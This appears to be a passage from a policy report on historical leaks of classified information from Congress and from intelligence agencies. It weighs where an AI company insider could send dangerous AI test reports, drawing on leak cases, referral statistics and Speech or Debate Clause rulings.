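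Progreso Weekly's *The CIA-in-Chile scandal at 50* (2024) reprints an account of what happened next from the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified records. Harrington asked Jerome Levinson, a Senate aide, what to do, and Levinson suggested writing to Senator Fulbright, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. In his letter of 18 July, Harrington summarised the secret testimony, including the $8 million the CIA had permission to spend on undermining Allende's government, and described the existing oversight machinery as "illusory".

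Fulbright, who had earlier received the Pentagon Papers and not released them, showed little interest in a major inquiry. So Levinson had lunch with Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* and gave him a copy of the letter. The paper ran the story on its front page on 8 September. The Archive's account draws on Levinson's unpublished memoir, so it is fairly strong evidence about who leaked the letter.

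Harrington got the blame, and by late September a House subcommittee was considering disciplining him, the Philadelphia Inquirer (1974) reported. A fellow Member filed a formal complaint against him a year later. According to the House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct's *Historical Summary of Conduct Cases in the House of Representatives* (2024), the committee, which handled ethics cases, voted 7–2 to investigate and then 7–3 to dismiss the complaint because it decided the information was not properly classified. The summary doesn't mention Levinson. Harrington had still spread closed-session testimony well beyond the subcommittee by writing to both Fulbright and the chairman of a House committee.

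The CIA's records are unusually direct evidence of the harm. The agency's Santiago station contacted its Chilean agents within two days of the story. One, inside the armed forces, reported that General Pinochet did not seem very upset but had called the disclosure "a dumb thing to do". Younger officers resented the suggestion that the United States had helped bring Allende down. Another agent took the news calmly but thought the US government should change its system to prevent such leaks. He was relieved that the story hadn't named *El Mercurio*, a newspaper the CIA had paid.

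Snider credits the leak with prompting the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to approve future covert actions and report them to committees of Congress. Colby denied having told the subcommittee that the aim was to "destabilize" Allende. Harrington replied in a letter to the editor, *And Chile* (1974), that he remained certain the word was in the transcript. The transcript was still classified fifty years later, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was.

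The House investigation of the intelligence agencies, chaired by Representative Otis Pike, led to a much larger leak. After classified information came out at a public committee hearing in 1975, President Ford stopped giving the committee more until the two sides agreed on how to decide what to publish. Someone then gave a draft of the final report to Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, and the *Village Voice* printed it in February 1976, before officials had finished checking it for secrets. The draft harshly criticized the agencies' performance in a series of crises, including the 1973 war in the Middle East and India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

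The House voted 269–115 to have its ethics committee find the source of the leak. The committee held three days of public hearings and subpoenaed Schorr, who refused to answer its questions. It declined to recommend punishing him. In its report, the committee concluded that the leak came from the legislative branch but could not identify who was responsible.

The most visible damage was to the House, which blocked official publication of the report. Snider writes that the experience left the House with a "sour taste". The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, but the House did not create its own until July 1977, and it took great care to distance the new committee from Pike's.

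The evidence that Speaker Jim Wright leaked classified information is weaker. In September 1988 he told reporters that CIA witnesses had described deliberate efforts to provoke Nicaragua's left-wing government into overreacting against its opponents. Republicans accused him of revealing secret testimony, which he denied. The House's volumes of precedents list a resolution, apparently about this episode, in which Dick Cheney and five colleagues sought an ethics inquiry into a possible disclosure of classified information. The resolution went to the Rules Committee. Wright resigned in 1989, but the charges against him concerned book sales, gifts and financial disclosure. Wright's remark is undisputed, but no inquiry established whether it disclosed anything classified.

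Representative Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, openly disclosed his information in a March 1995 letter to President Clinton. He wrote that Julio Roberto Alpirez, a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll, was responsible for killing Michael DeVine, an American innkeeper, and Efraín Bámaca, a rebel leader married to an American lawyer. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the CIA's acting director, William Studeman, called Torricelli's claim of a cover-up "completely false and utterly irresponsible".

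All Representatives had begun swearing a new House secrecy oath only that January. Torricelli defended himself in a floor statement printed in the Congressional Record, saying he had never attended a classified briefing on Guatemala or received classified information about it. He had also consulted his party's leader in the House before writing to the President.

Torricelli got his information from Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who had earlier assured him and the intelligence committee that the government knew nothing about what had happened to Bámaca. When Nuccio learned otherwise, he waited months for someone else in the department to correct the record. On 17 March he told Torricelli, and within a week the accusation was public. The CIA's director later revoked Nuccio's security clearance, according to Consortium News.

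Torricelli was partly right. The CIA fired two former station chiefs and reprimanded seven other officials. According to Democracy Now!'s *The CIA in Guatemala*, a presidential panel reported in 1996 that the agency had knowingly hired informants suspected of killings and torture, but concluded that Alpirez had not killed either man. Torricelli questioned that conclusion. If the panel was correct, he had publicly named a paid informant as a murderer on evidence that didn't support the accusation.

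The House ethics committee's historical summary lists a complaint about Torricelli's use of a fax machine but no Guatemala case against him. The House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct's *Summary of Activities* (1997) records that the committee sent every Member and employee a memo about the classified-information oath in July 1995. The memo was probably a response to the Guatemala affair.

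Nuccio's case is more relevant to an AI insider than Torricelli's. Nuccio told one member of the right committee, Torricelli, about something he believed the government had hidden. He had no control over what Torricelli did next, and he suffered worse consequences. Congress passed the whistleblower law for intelligence employees three years later, but it protects a disclosure only if the employee follows its procedure, which goes through an inspector general.

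### Draft reports and witnesses

Some leaks from Congress concern a committee's own work. In January 1987 Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat who had been vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, let an NBC reporter see a draft report on the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The draft was unclassified, but the committee had voted not to release it. Leahy left the committee and admitted the leak in July. His case shows that a Member will sometimes defy a committee's vote, but it is weak evidence that Members leak classified information.

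People often remember James Wolfe as a leaker of classified information. He was the Senate intelligence committee's director of security for more than 28 years and was in charge of receiving and managing the secrets that the agencies sent it. In April 2017 the FBI began looking for the source of classified information in a news article. When agents interviewed Wolfe that December, he lied about which reporters he had been in contact with.

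Wolfe pleaded guilty in October 2018 to one count of making a false statement. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*, he admitted that on two days in October 2017 he gave a reporter non-public but unclassified information about a witness the committee had subpoenaed. He also admitted lying about his contacts with three other reporters, one of whom had co-written the article that started the investigation.

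Prosecutors told the court they had found no evidence that Wolfe disclosed classified information, Courthouse News reported. They still asked for two years in prison, partly because he had repeatedly given away sensitive facts about the committee's investigations. The judge sentenced him to two months and fined him $7,500. In court he apologised for having "broken the rules of the committee, and then lied about it", according to BuzzFeed News' *Former Senate Intelligence Committee Staffer James Wolfe Will Serve Two Months*. The case did not establish who leaked the classified information in the article.

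Wolfe's disclosure would still alarm someone thinking of testifying against an AI company. The engineer in the earlier examples may worry less about the attack code than about the employer learning who has talked to the committee. Laws on classified information don't protect that fact. The committee relied on its own rules to keep it secret, and Wolfe, its head of security, broke them.

### The messages of 10 September

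The case closest to a leak of technical methods involved two Arabic messages that the NSA intercepted on 10 September 2001. They read "The match is about to begin" and "Tomorrow is zero hour", but the NSA did not translate them until 12 September, the day after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, discussed them with the intelligence committees in a closed session on 19 June 2002. CNN broadcast them shortly afterwards, citing congressional sources.

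An enemy who sees the exact words of his own message in the news learns that someone can read that channel. Officials were furious. Outside the Beltway's *Shelby Leaked Classified Material*, quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that a CIA official scolded the committee members after they had returned to their closed hearing. But it also says that the *Post* printed the messages the next day and cited senior intelligence officials. People in the executive branch were apparently willing to discuss the messages once television had reported them.

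Vice President Cheney publicly rebuked the committees. Their four leaders then asked the FBI to investigate the leaks, partly to avoid suggestions of a cover-up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Major battle brewing over leaks in Senate*. This was awkward because the committees were investigating the FBI's own failures before the attacks. A former intelligence official told the newspaper that the leak inquiry had already delayed the committees' work.

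Suspicion fell on Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, then the senior Republican on the Senate committee. The *Post* reported that Carl Cameron, a Fox News correspondent, had told the FBI that Shelby gave him the messages. Fox News' *Shelby Still Denies 9/11 Leak* reports that Shelby's office said he had "never knowingly compromised classified information" and complained that law enforcement sources were speaking against him anonymously. CNN didn't cooperate with the investigation, according to Roll Call's *Ethics Weighs Shelby Referral* (2004).

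The Justice Department brought no charges and in July 2004 referred the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee, which dropped it in November 2005. Benen (2005) called the committee's reasons "a little murky". Cameron had no obvious reason to invent the story, so the allegation is serious, but no court or committee found it proven.

The two leaked sentences were only four and six words long, so anyone in the closed session could remember them, and the leaker did not need to smuggle out a document.

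### Leaks blamed on Congress

Officials have sometimes accused Congress of leaks that probably started elsewhere. In 1988 the *Washington Post* reported that President Reagan had authorised covert action to help remove Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama. A senior White House aide said the story "proves you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". David Boren, the Democratic chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, and William Cohen, its senior Republican, replied that reporters had asked them about the plan before the administration briefed the committee. They accused the administration of leaking the plan to "set up" the committee.

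TIME thought it more likely that someone wanted to reassure Noriega's opponents in Panama that Washington hadn't abandoned them. The newspaper's editors said that news of the briefing had alerted them, and that they then got the story from sources in both branches. Congress may have contributed to this leak, but the early questions make it hard to believe the committee was the original source.

Boren and Cohen weren't the first to make this complaint. In 1985 the CIA's director, William Casey, accused the Senate intelligence committee of leaks. Its Republican chairman, Dave Durenberger, answered him a year later when both spoke on a panel. *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks* (Connell, 1986) reports that he said the administration had disclosed secrets when it wanted support for bombing Libya and for aid to the Nicaraguan rebels. He said Casey himself had left a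 White House briefing and revealed that Russian pilots were flying reconnaissance aircraft in Nicaragua. Durenberger believed agencies were cutting off information to the committees because of leaks the committees had nothing to do with.

Durenberger was defending his own committee, so his word alone isn't enough. But a member of one of the intelligence committees wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Plugging the Torrent of Secrets* that the administration had by then dismissed two of its own appointees, at the State Department and the Pentagon, after identifying them as sources of leaks.

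### The cases compared

The table grades each case by the evidence about who made the disclosure. "Known harm" means harm on the public record, and agencies may have found more in unpublished damage assessments.

| Case | What came out | Who disclosed it | Known harm | How it ended | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1974 | Summary of secret CIA testimony on covert action | Jerome Levinson, a Senate aide, using Harrington's letter | Worry among CIA agents; resentment in Chile's army | Ethics committee dismissed the complaint against Harrington | Proven against Levinson; Harrington wrongly blamed for the press leak |
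| Pike report, 1976 | Draft report on the agencies' performance | Unknown person in the legislative branch | Damage to the House's standing | Inquiry found no individual | Proven against Congress, not a person |
| Iran-Contra draft, 1987 | Unclassified draft report | Senator Leahy | None known | Leahy left the committee | Admitted |
| Nicaragua, 1988 | Remark about CIA efforts to provoke the government | Speaker Wright | None known | No finding on the remark | Remark public; breach of secrecy alleged |
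| Guatemala, 1995 | Name and alleged crimes of a CIA informant | Representative Torricelli, told by a State Department official | Exposure of the informant; the official lost his clearance | Ethics committee lists no case | Disclosure admitted; breach of secrecy disputed |
| 10 September messages, 2002 | Words of two NSA intercepts | Allegedly Senator Shelby | Possible warning to terrorists; delay to the committees' inquiry | No charges; Ethics Committee dropped it | Alleged |
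| Wolfe, 2018 | Unclassified facts about a committee witness | James Wolfe, Senate committee security director | Exposure of a confidential investigation | Two months in prison for lying to the FBI | Admitted; no evidence of a classified leak |
| Noriega, 1988 | Existence of a plan for covert action | Sources in both branches, according to the newspaper | None known | No source named | Congress probably wrongly blamed as the original source |

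### What leaked, and from whom

Five of the seven congressional cases concerned covert action, official misconduct or the agencies' performance. The Wolfe case concerned a witness, and only the September messages came close to revealing a technical method. None of the seven involved a weapon design, a cipher or instructions for an attack. Members of Congress did reveal technical facts much earlier, most famously in remarks about submarines in 1943 and the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

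The obvious explanation is that politicians leak information they can use politically. Harrington's letter showed that officials had misled Congress, and Torricelli could accuse the CIA of protecting a murderer. A politician would have little use for two thousand lines of attack code in a speech. If the pattern holds for AI, the part of the engineer's report most likely to leak is the evidence that managers knew about a danger and released the model anyway. Leaking that evidence could embarrass the company and might expose the engineer, but it wouldn't help anyone attack a control system.

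Congress may have leaked few technical details only because the agencies were careful to withhold them. That explanation is much less reassuring, because an AI insider's file could contain far more operational detail than committees are used to handling.

People who leak documents also tend to leak them whole. Levinson gave Hersh all of Harrington's letter, and the *Village Voice* got the Pike committee's draft before anyone had finished removing the classified material. An aide who wanted to expose an AI company's managers might send a reporter the engineer's entire report, including attack code that the aide had no wish to publish or did not even know was there.

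Several of the leaks came from people who thought the proper channels had failed. Levinson went to the press after Fulbright did nothing. Daniel Ellsberg had done the same with the Pentagon Papers three years earlier. Nuccio spoke up after waiting months for others in his department to act. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a warning is more likely to reach the newspapers if a committee ignores it than if the committee visibly acts on it.

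More of these cases involve Members than staff. Leahy, Wright and Torricelli made disclosures themselves, and Shelby allegedly did. The two staff cases involved Levinson and Wolfe, and nobody knows who leaked the Pike report. This fits Snider's view that it is Members who have political battles to win. He also found that few Members would be bold enough to release classified information directly, since there are "many subtle ways" to work it into a political argument. Some avoid leaking by asking the agencies for a declassified version that they can quote.

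Many of these cases also involve intelligence committees. Leahy and Shelby sat on the Senate's and Wolfe worked for it, Pike's was a temporary one, and Torricelli sat on the House's, although he learned about Alpirez from Nuccio. But these committees hold most of the secrets in Congress, so they would have the most leaks even if their members were more careful than everyone else. In 1988 alone, the CIA gave Congress more than 1,000 intelligence briefings and over 4,000 classified publications, according to Snider. The known problems, Wright's disputed remark and the Noriega story, are very few compared with that volume.

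### Leaks that nobody traces

Seven known cases in 44 years is about one every six years, but other leaks may never have been traced. If all seven were real leaks from Congress and investigators trace only one leak in twenty, the true number would be about 140, or three a year. Nobody knows what share they trace. One congressional aide told Snider that "they aren't writing any tickets on this freeway," meaning that nobody enforced the rules.

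Investigators mostly fail to identify leakers because the only witnesses are the leaker and the reporter. Schorr refused to name his source, and CNN wouldn't help the FBI. Snider names no source for the 1969 leak to the *New York Times* about Soviet missiles. Both the executive branch and Fulbright's committee knew the secret estimate's conclusions, so attributing the leak to either would be a guess.

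Untraced leaks also distort the comparison between Members and staff. Wright and Torricelli are on the list because they spoke in their own names. An aide who speaks privately to a reporter leaves much less evidence, and Levinson's part in the Chile story would be hard to prove without his memoir. The true share of leaks from staff could easily be higher than two in seven.

The cases are also fairly old. All predate the AI systems that now worry insiders, and only Wolfe's comes from the period when most Members had smartphones and large social media followings.

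A leak of the engineer's attack code would probably be missing from the record. When classified information appears in the press, the agency that owns it can ask the Justice Department to investigate, as happened in the inquiry that caught Wolfe. No government agency owns unmarked company material. If an aide passed the code to a friend at a security firm, and the friend passed it on, the company might complain, but the FBI would have no classified leak to investigate.

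## Whether agencies leak less than Congress

Leaks from Congress are a reason to send dangerous AI material to an agency instead only if agencies leak less. Nobody has a reliable count of leaks from either. Most leaks of classified information probably come from the executive branch, which employs nearly everyone who can read it. Congress may well leak more per person. But the largest known losses of technical secrets, including working attack code, have come from agencies.

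### Attempts to count leaks

One measure of leaks is the number of referrals, which are agencies' requests for the Justice Department to investigate them. In 1986 seven agencies reported 144 unauthorised disclosures and referred 48 of them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sued for more recent records. POGO's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* reports 120 referrals in 2017, the most in any year since 2005. There were 88 in 2018, 71 in 2019 and 55 in the first nine months of 2020. The CIA made more than 64% of the referrals in the records and the NSA about 15%.

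The 2017 peak partly reflects a change in what the CIA chose to refer. In the previous decade, the CIA made 93% of its referrals in the year it opened a file on the suspected leak. In 2017 that was true of only 41% of its 75 referrals, so about 44 came from files opened in earlier years. Without those, the government's total would have been about 76, close to the totals for the next two years. David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's leak investigations at the time, told reporters that a higher percentage of the referrals were too weak to justify opening a case.

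Referrals also don't show which branch leaked. The CIA produces much of the intelligence that other agencies and congressional committees use, so a leak of CIA material could come from any of them. An anonymous former CIA official recalled broad agreement inside the agency that the leaks were coming largely from the House intelligence committee, but the CIA had a reason to blame someone else. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because the government removed the news articles' titles from the records.

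Republican staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee counted news stories instead. Their July 2017 report listed at least 125 stories containing leaked information that could damage national security, published between President Trump's inauguration and 25 May. That is about one a day, several times the rate at which agencies were referring new leaks. The Benton Institute's *In the Trenches of Trump's Leak War* accepts that a few of the disclosures, such as transcripts of the President's private calls with foreign leaders, were astonishing, but describes most of the list as a chronology of the news. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *US Senate report on leaks and national security is deeply flawed* (2017) objects that the senators published the names of more than 100 reporters.

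The number of news stories is a poor measure of the number of leaks, because five newspapers can get their material from the same leaker and a single story can draw on a dozen officials.

### Accusations between the branches

Each branch has blamed the other for leaks for decades, usually without naming a leaker. In a 1985 letter about one press story, CIA director William Casey accused the intelligence committees of leaking. Someone then leaked the letter. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Activities* (1989) says that the story turned out to rest on material the committees had never received, but that people kept repeating the accusation. The committee was defending itself, although Casey could have contradicted such a specific claim if it was false.

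Senator Dave Durenberger, the committee's chairman, replied in April 1986 that executive officials were largely to blame. His main example, as Engelberg reported in *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* (1986), was a newspaper column by Rowland Evans and Robert Novak that quoted a classified CIA report on how hard it was to check Soviet compliance with arms control treaties. Durenberger said the disclosure had helped one side of an argument inside the administration before President Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

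That November the same two columnists blamed Congress. Evans and Novak (1986) wrote in *Congress Is Crippling the CIA* that 31 members of the intelligence committees and more than 60 staff heard about proposed covert operations, and quoted a Republican congressman who said that any of them could stop one by calling a reporter. This was a fair point about incentives, but if Durenberger was right about the columnists' sources, they also had a reason to direct suspicion away from the administration.

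In 1998, CIA director George Tenet told a Senate committee that secrets were leaking primarily through the executive branch, according to Government Executive's *CIA Chief* (1998). Senator John Glenn replied that Congress needed to tighten up its own operation too. Both men were admitting problems on their own side, which makes their statements better evidence than accusations against the other side would be. The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, wanted executive leakers prosecuted as well as fired, but four years later he was the main suspect in the leak of the September 2001 intercepts.

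POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight* attributes to Tenet the more precise claim that 95% of leaks come from the executive branch, but doesn't explain how he reached that number. Even if he counted carefully, he ran one agency among many and could have been blaming the others.

The wording of news stories doesn't show which branch leaked, either. In November 1985 the *Washington Post* reported that Nicaragua was receiving Polish helicopters, citing "government officials with access to the latest intelligence reports". That description fits a Senate aide as well as a White House official. The Intercept's *Reagan Administration “Cavalierly” Leaked NSA Signals Intelligence* (2016) cites the NSA analyst who wrote the underlying report as saying that the administration gave the intelligence to the press, apparently without telling the NSA.

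### Why the executive tolerates some leaks

The helicopter story is hard to classify. If a senior official approved the disclosure to win support for a policy, it was arguably an authorised release, though the NSA would have called it a leak. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, coined "pleak" for disclosures between a leak and a "plant", a story that officials place in the press. He argued that pleaks make up much of what people call leaking.

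Pozen, a law professor who had worked at the State Department and for a senator, wanted to explain why the government rarely punishes leaks that it fiercely condemns. He counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years since the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under President Obama. The usual explanation for the small number is that investigators can't identify the leaker and that a trial would reveal more secrets. The Justice Department does ask agencies whether the published material is true and whether they could declassify it for a trial, which may discourage them from pursuing a case.

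Pozen thought these obstacles were real but only part of the explanation, because senior officials also benefit from leaks. If the government punished every unauthorised source, readers, including foreign governments, would know that any unpunished disclosure had official approval. By tolerating some ordinary leaks, officials make it harder to tell which disclosures they planted themselves. Leaks also reassure Congress and the press that the government can't hide everything, and help officials learn what other agencies are doing. Pozen argued that informal sanctions kept most disclosures within limits the executive could accept.

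His evidence included about two dozen interviews with current and former officials, mostly lawyers speaking anonymously, and records he requested from a dozen agencies. This evidence supports his account of executive incentives but doesn't include a leak rate to compare with Congress's. Durenberger made a similar complaint in 1986. Connell quotes him telling a meeting of journalists that he knew of no effort "to restrain or to punish the officials that were responsible" for several damaging disclosures.

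Later prosecutions fit the theory fairly well. POGO's records seem to match the cases of Reality Winner, Terry Albury, Daniel Hale and Henry Kyle Frese. They were analysts, linguists or agents, not senior officials. General James Cartwright is an exception. Investigators pursued him over disclosures about a secret cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, and he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI. President Obama pardoned him before sentencing.

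Applied to AI material, Pozen's argument suggests that an official who wanted stricter rules could give a reporter an alarming test score with little fear of prosecution. The official, like a politician, would gain little by leaking the attack code.

### Leaks per person with access

Even if the executive branch produced 95% of leaks, it could still be the safer place for a secret, because it has far more people. According to POGO's testimony to Congress, 1,194,962 people had access to Top Secret information in October 2017. Historically, about half of the people with such access have been contractors. Nobody outside Congress knows how many of its staff hold clearances. POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) describes an amendment that would have required Congress to report the number, as the executive branch does, but the amendment never reached a vote.

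A rough estimate starts with two cleared aides for each of the 435 Representatives and 100 Senators, or 1,070 in total. Committees and the extra Senate places would add more, but some offices won't use both places. If 1,500 staff hold clearances, about 2,035 people in Congress can read classified papers, including the 535 Members.

The table counts each of the 120 referrals in 2017 as one leak and divides them between the executive branch and Congress under different assumptions. Tenet's figure of 95% for the executive branch would leave six leaks from Congress.

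| Assumption | Executive leaks per 100,000 people | Congressional leaks per 100,000 people | Congress's rate relative to the executive's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress leaked 1 of the 120 | 10.0 | 49 | 5 times |
| Congress leaked 6 of the 120 | 9.5 | 295 | 31 times |
| Congress leaked 6, and only 60,000 officials hold secrets that reporters want | 190 | 295 | 1.6 times |

On these numbers, Tenet's figure implies that someone in Congress is 31 times as likely to leak as someone in the executive branch, even though people quote it to defend Congress. The rates would be equal only if Congress were responsible for about one leak in 590.

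The last row is probably the fairest, although its 60,000 is a guess. Many cleared people maintain equipment or guard buildings and never see anything a newspaper would print, while Members hear about the most contentious programmes. *US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*, a 1986 article, reports that more than four million people had some access to classified information at the time, while between 125,000 and 185,000 could read highly sensitive intelligence such as intercepted communications.

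Measuring leaks per secret instead of per person gives an equally unstable answer. According to the same article, the government was classifying about 20 million documents a year, of which 350,000 were Top Secret or higher. Agencies reported 144 disclosures in 1986, or one for every 139,000 classified documents and one for every 2,400 of the most secret. The 20 million included trivial documents, such as some foreign newspaper clippings that the State Department had classified. Two years later, the CIA alone gave Congress about 5,000 briefings and publications. If Congress leaked seven secrets a year, about 5% of the 1986 total, that would be one for every 700 items it received from the CIA.

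People at the CIA also knew every one of those 5,000 items, so telling Congress could only add to the risk. An AI engineer, however, can give an unclassified report to a committee without any agency holding a copy. Twenty committee readers then carry about the same risk as fifty agency readers if each committee reader is 2.5 times as likely to leak. Some ratios in the table are above 2.5 and others are below it, so the rates can't show which recipient is safer.

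### Technical secrets that agencies lost

A count also gives a trivial disclosure the same weight as a disastrous one. In June 2013 *The Guardian* began publishing documents about mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, although only a small share of them appeared in the press. POGO found that the NSA sent the Justice Department two referrals on the day of the first story, and a leak of a single paragraph about helicopters could have produced one.

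The CIA lost material much more like the engineer's attack code. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing details of the agency's hacking tools, which Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had stolen the year before. An internal CIA review estimated the theft at 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. It found that staff shared administrator passwords, and that the agency might never have noticed the loss if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet. A judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, partly for unrelated crimes.

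The NSA's loss of its attack tools did more visible damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers, forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. No known leak from Congress has caused comparable harm.

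Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted Top Secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023, apparently to impress his friends. Like Snowden and Schulte, he worked on computer systems rather than policy. Their cases weaken the argument that an agency can confine a dangerous file to a few chosen officials, because the people who run the network may be able to read it too.

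Senior officials can also disclose secrets by mistake. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat on Signal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the chat to share the timing of air strikes in Yemen shortly before they began. The administration denied that the messages were classified. The Pentagon's inspector general later concluded that sending them over an unapproved system could have endangered American pilots.

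Agencies have also failed to secure dangerous information that isn't classified. In January 2024 hackers broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Companies with dangerous chemicals had used it to submit their security plans and descriptions of their sites' weaknesses. The agency said it found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but warned the companies that the hackers might have had access to it. Although this was an intrusion rather than a leak, both risks matter to an engineer deciding where to send attack code.

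The worst losses came from agencies partly because agencies held more sensitive material than Congress. Congress has never held a store of hacking tools like the CIA's, for example.

Small leaks can also do serious harm, because a single sentence can be enough to identify a source or an AI whistleblower. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized*, Durenberger said that Nicaragua arrested three low-level officials for working with the CIA two weeks after a newspaper reported that the United States had a "mole" in the Nicaraguan government. The timing might have been a coincidence, and Durenberger was in a long feud with Casey.

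### A fair comparison for AI material

A fair test would compare what happens when an agency and a committee receive the same kind of AI report. It would separate evidence of danger from operational detail, because a committee could often leak evidence of danger without ever leaking operational detail. It would also count accidents and hacking as well as deliberate leaks, and record everyone who could open the file, including computer administrators.

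Investigators would need a way to tell where a leaked copy came from. A company could give each recipient a slightly different version, for example by changing the order of examples in an appendix. Investigators could then tell which office a complete leaked document came from, but not who repeated one fact from memory.

Even a well-designed comparison would need far more cases than anyone is likely to have. Suppose committees leak 2% of dangerous AI files in a year and agencies leak 1%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 files in each branch for a good chance of detecting the difference. A few dozen files without a leak would be consistent with either rate.

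In the meantime, inspectors could learn more by checking how each office handles the files it already has. They could ask who can open an AI company's test report, whether attack code is stored on a networked computer, and how quickly anyone would notice if a file were copied and taken out. Agencies already have inspectors general who could do this. Congress could start by publishing the number of its staff who hold clearances.

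## What happens to a lawmaker or aide who discloses secrets

A Member who reads a secret aloud in the House or Senate can't go to prison for it, because under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, Members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say there. The Clause doesn't cover a Member's posts online or an aide's messages to a reporter, and it doesn't protect the insider who supplied the material. The immunity is therefore weaker evidence that secrets aren't safe in Congress than people who favour agencies often assume. Congress also rarely punishes its own members for disclosures, which is a bigger weakness than the immunity.

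### Three Supreme Court cases

On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a meeting of the subcommittee on public buildings, which he chaired, and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers. He then put all 47 volumes in the public record. Leonard Rodberg, whom Gravel had hired that day, helped him. The press later reported that Gravel had arranged for Beacon Press to publish the papers, and a grand jury investigating the disclosures subpoenaed Rodberg.

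The government complained that the midnight subcommittee meeting at which Senator Mike Gravel disclosed the Pentagon Papers was unauthorised. Gravel, who chaired the subcommittee on public buildings, replied that the Vietnam War had reduced the money available for those buildings, and the trial judge declined to examine whether that was a good enough reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gravel v. United States* (1972) held that nobody could prosecute or question Gravel over what he did at the meeting. His aide, Leonard Rodberg, had the same protection for helping him, because Members can't do their work without aides, but Gravel could waive Rodberg's protection.

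The Court refused to protect the deal with Beacon Press, which it called "in no way essential to the deliberations of the Senate". It also let the grand jury ask Rodberg where the papers came from, as long as the questions didn't concern legislative acts. A Senator could therefore read the engineer's attack code into the record without legal risk, but prosecutors could still question the Senator's aide to find the engineer.

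*Doe v. McMillan* (1973) concerned a House committee's 450-page report on schools in Washington, D.C. About 45 pages contained absence lists, test papers and disciplinary records that named individual pupils. Their parents sued for invasion of privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for compiling the report, and that the members were also immune for voting to publish it, even if the names served no purpose. But officials who distributed the report to the public, such as the Public Printer, had no automatic immunity if they went beyond what Congress's work reasonably required. The case dealt only with private lawsuits. *Gravel* had left open what happens when a whole chamber orders publication.

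In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the scientist Ronald Hutchinson sued Senator William Proxmire for defamation after Proxmire gave a "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending to agencies that funded Hutchinson's research on aggression. Proxmire prepared a Senate speech mocking the work, sent the text as a press release to 275 members of the news media and repeated the attack in a newsletter to about 100,000 people. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the speech but not the press release or the newsletter.

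Proxmire wasn't sure he had delivered the speech, and thought he might only have inserted it in the Congressional Record. The Court assumed, without deciding, that an inserted speech has the same immunity as a spoken one. If so, a Member could publish attack code in the Record with immunity, even if it was too long to read aloud.

Courts still look at what the Member did, and being on official business isn't enough for immunity. In August 2026 a federal appeals court let prosecutors proceed with two assault charges against Representative LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, over a clash with officers during an inspection of an immigration detention centre. According to Roll Call's *Rep. McIver not immune from prosecution, appeals court says* (2026), the majority called her alleged conduct "unambiguously non-legislative" and sent a third charge back to the lower court.

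### Four ways to expose an attack method

Suppose an agency has classified a method that an AI model found for breaking into control systems, and the method reaches a congressional office. The table applies the three Supreme Court cases to four ways the method might then become public.

| What happens | Who could face prosecution | Who could face a lawsuit | Who could face discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
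| A Member reads it on the floor | The insider who supplied it unlawfully | The insider | The Member |
| A Member posts it online | The Member, any aide who helped, and the insider | Possibly the Member and the aide; the insider | The Member and the aide |
| An aide sends it to a reporter | The aide, a Member who ordered it, and the insider | Possibly the aide and the Member; the insider | The aide, and a Member who ordered it |
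| A committee prints it in a report | The insider; the law is unsettled for people who distribute the report to the public | Possibly the distributors; the insider | Members and staff who bypassed the required release vote |

An aide who helps with a floor speech or a committee report is immune for that help, but not for breaking the law to get the material. *Gravel* states that the Clause doesn't excuse crimes committed while preparing for a legislative act. A Member who reads the method on the floor and then posts a video of the speech is immune only for the reading.

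Lawsuits over online posts are harder to win now than *Hutchinson* suggests. A 1988 law generally makes the federal government the defendant when someone sues under state law over a federal employee's official acts, and the government can't be sued for libel. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the government's immunity barred a libel suit over tweets by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Deb Haaland. An AI company could try suing over its trade secrets, but the 2016 trade-secrets act exempts lawful activity by government bodies. These limits on civil suits don't protect a Member from prosecution.

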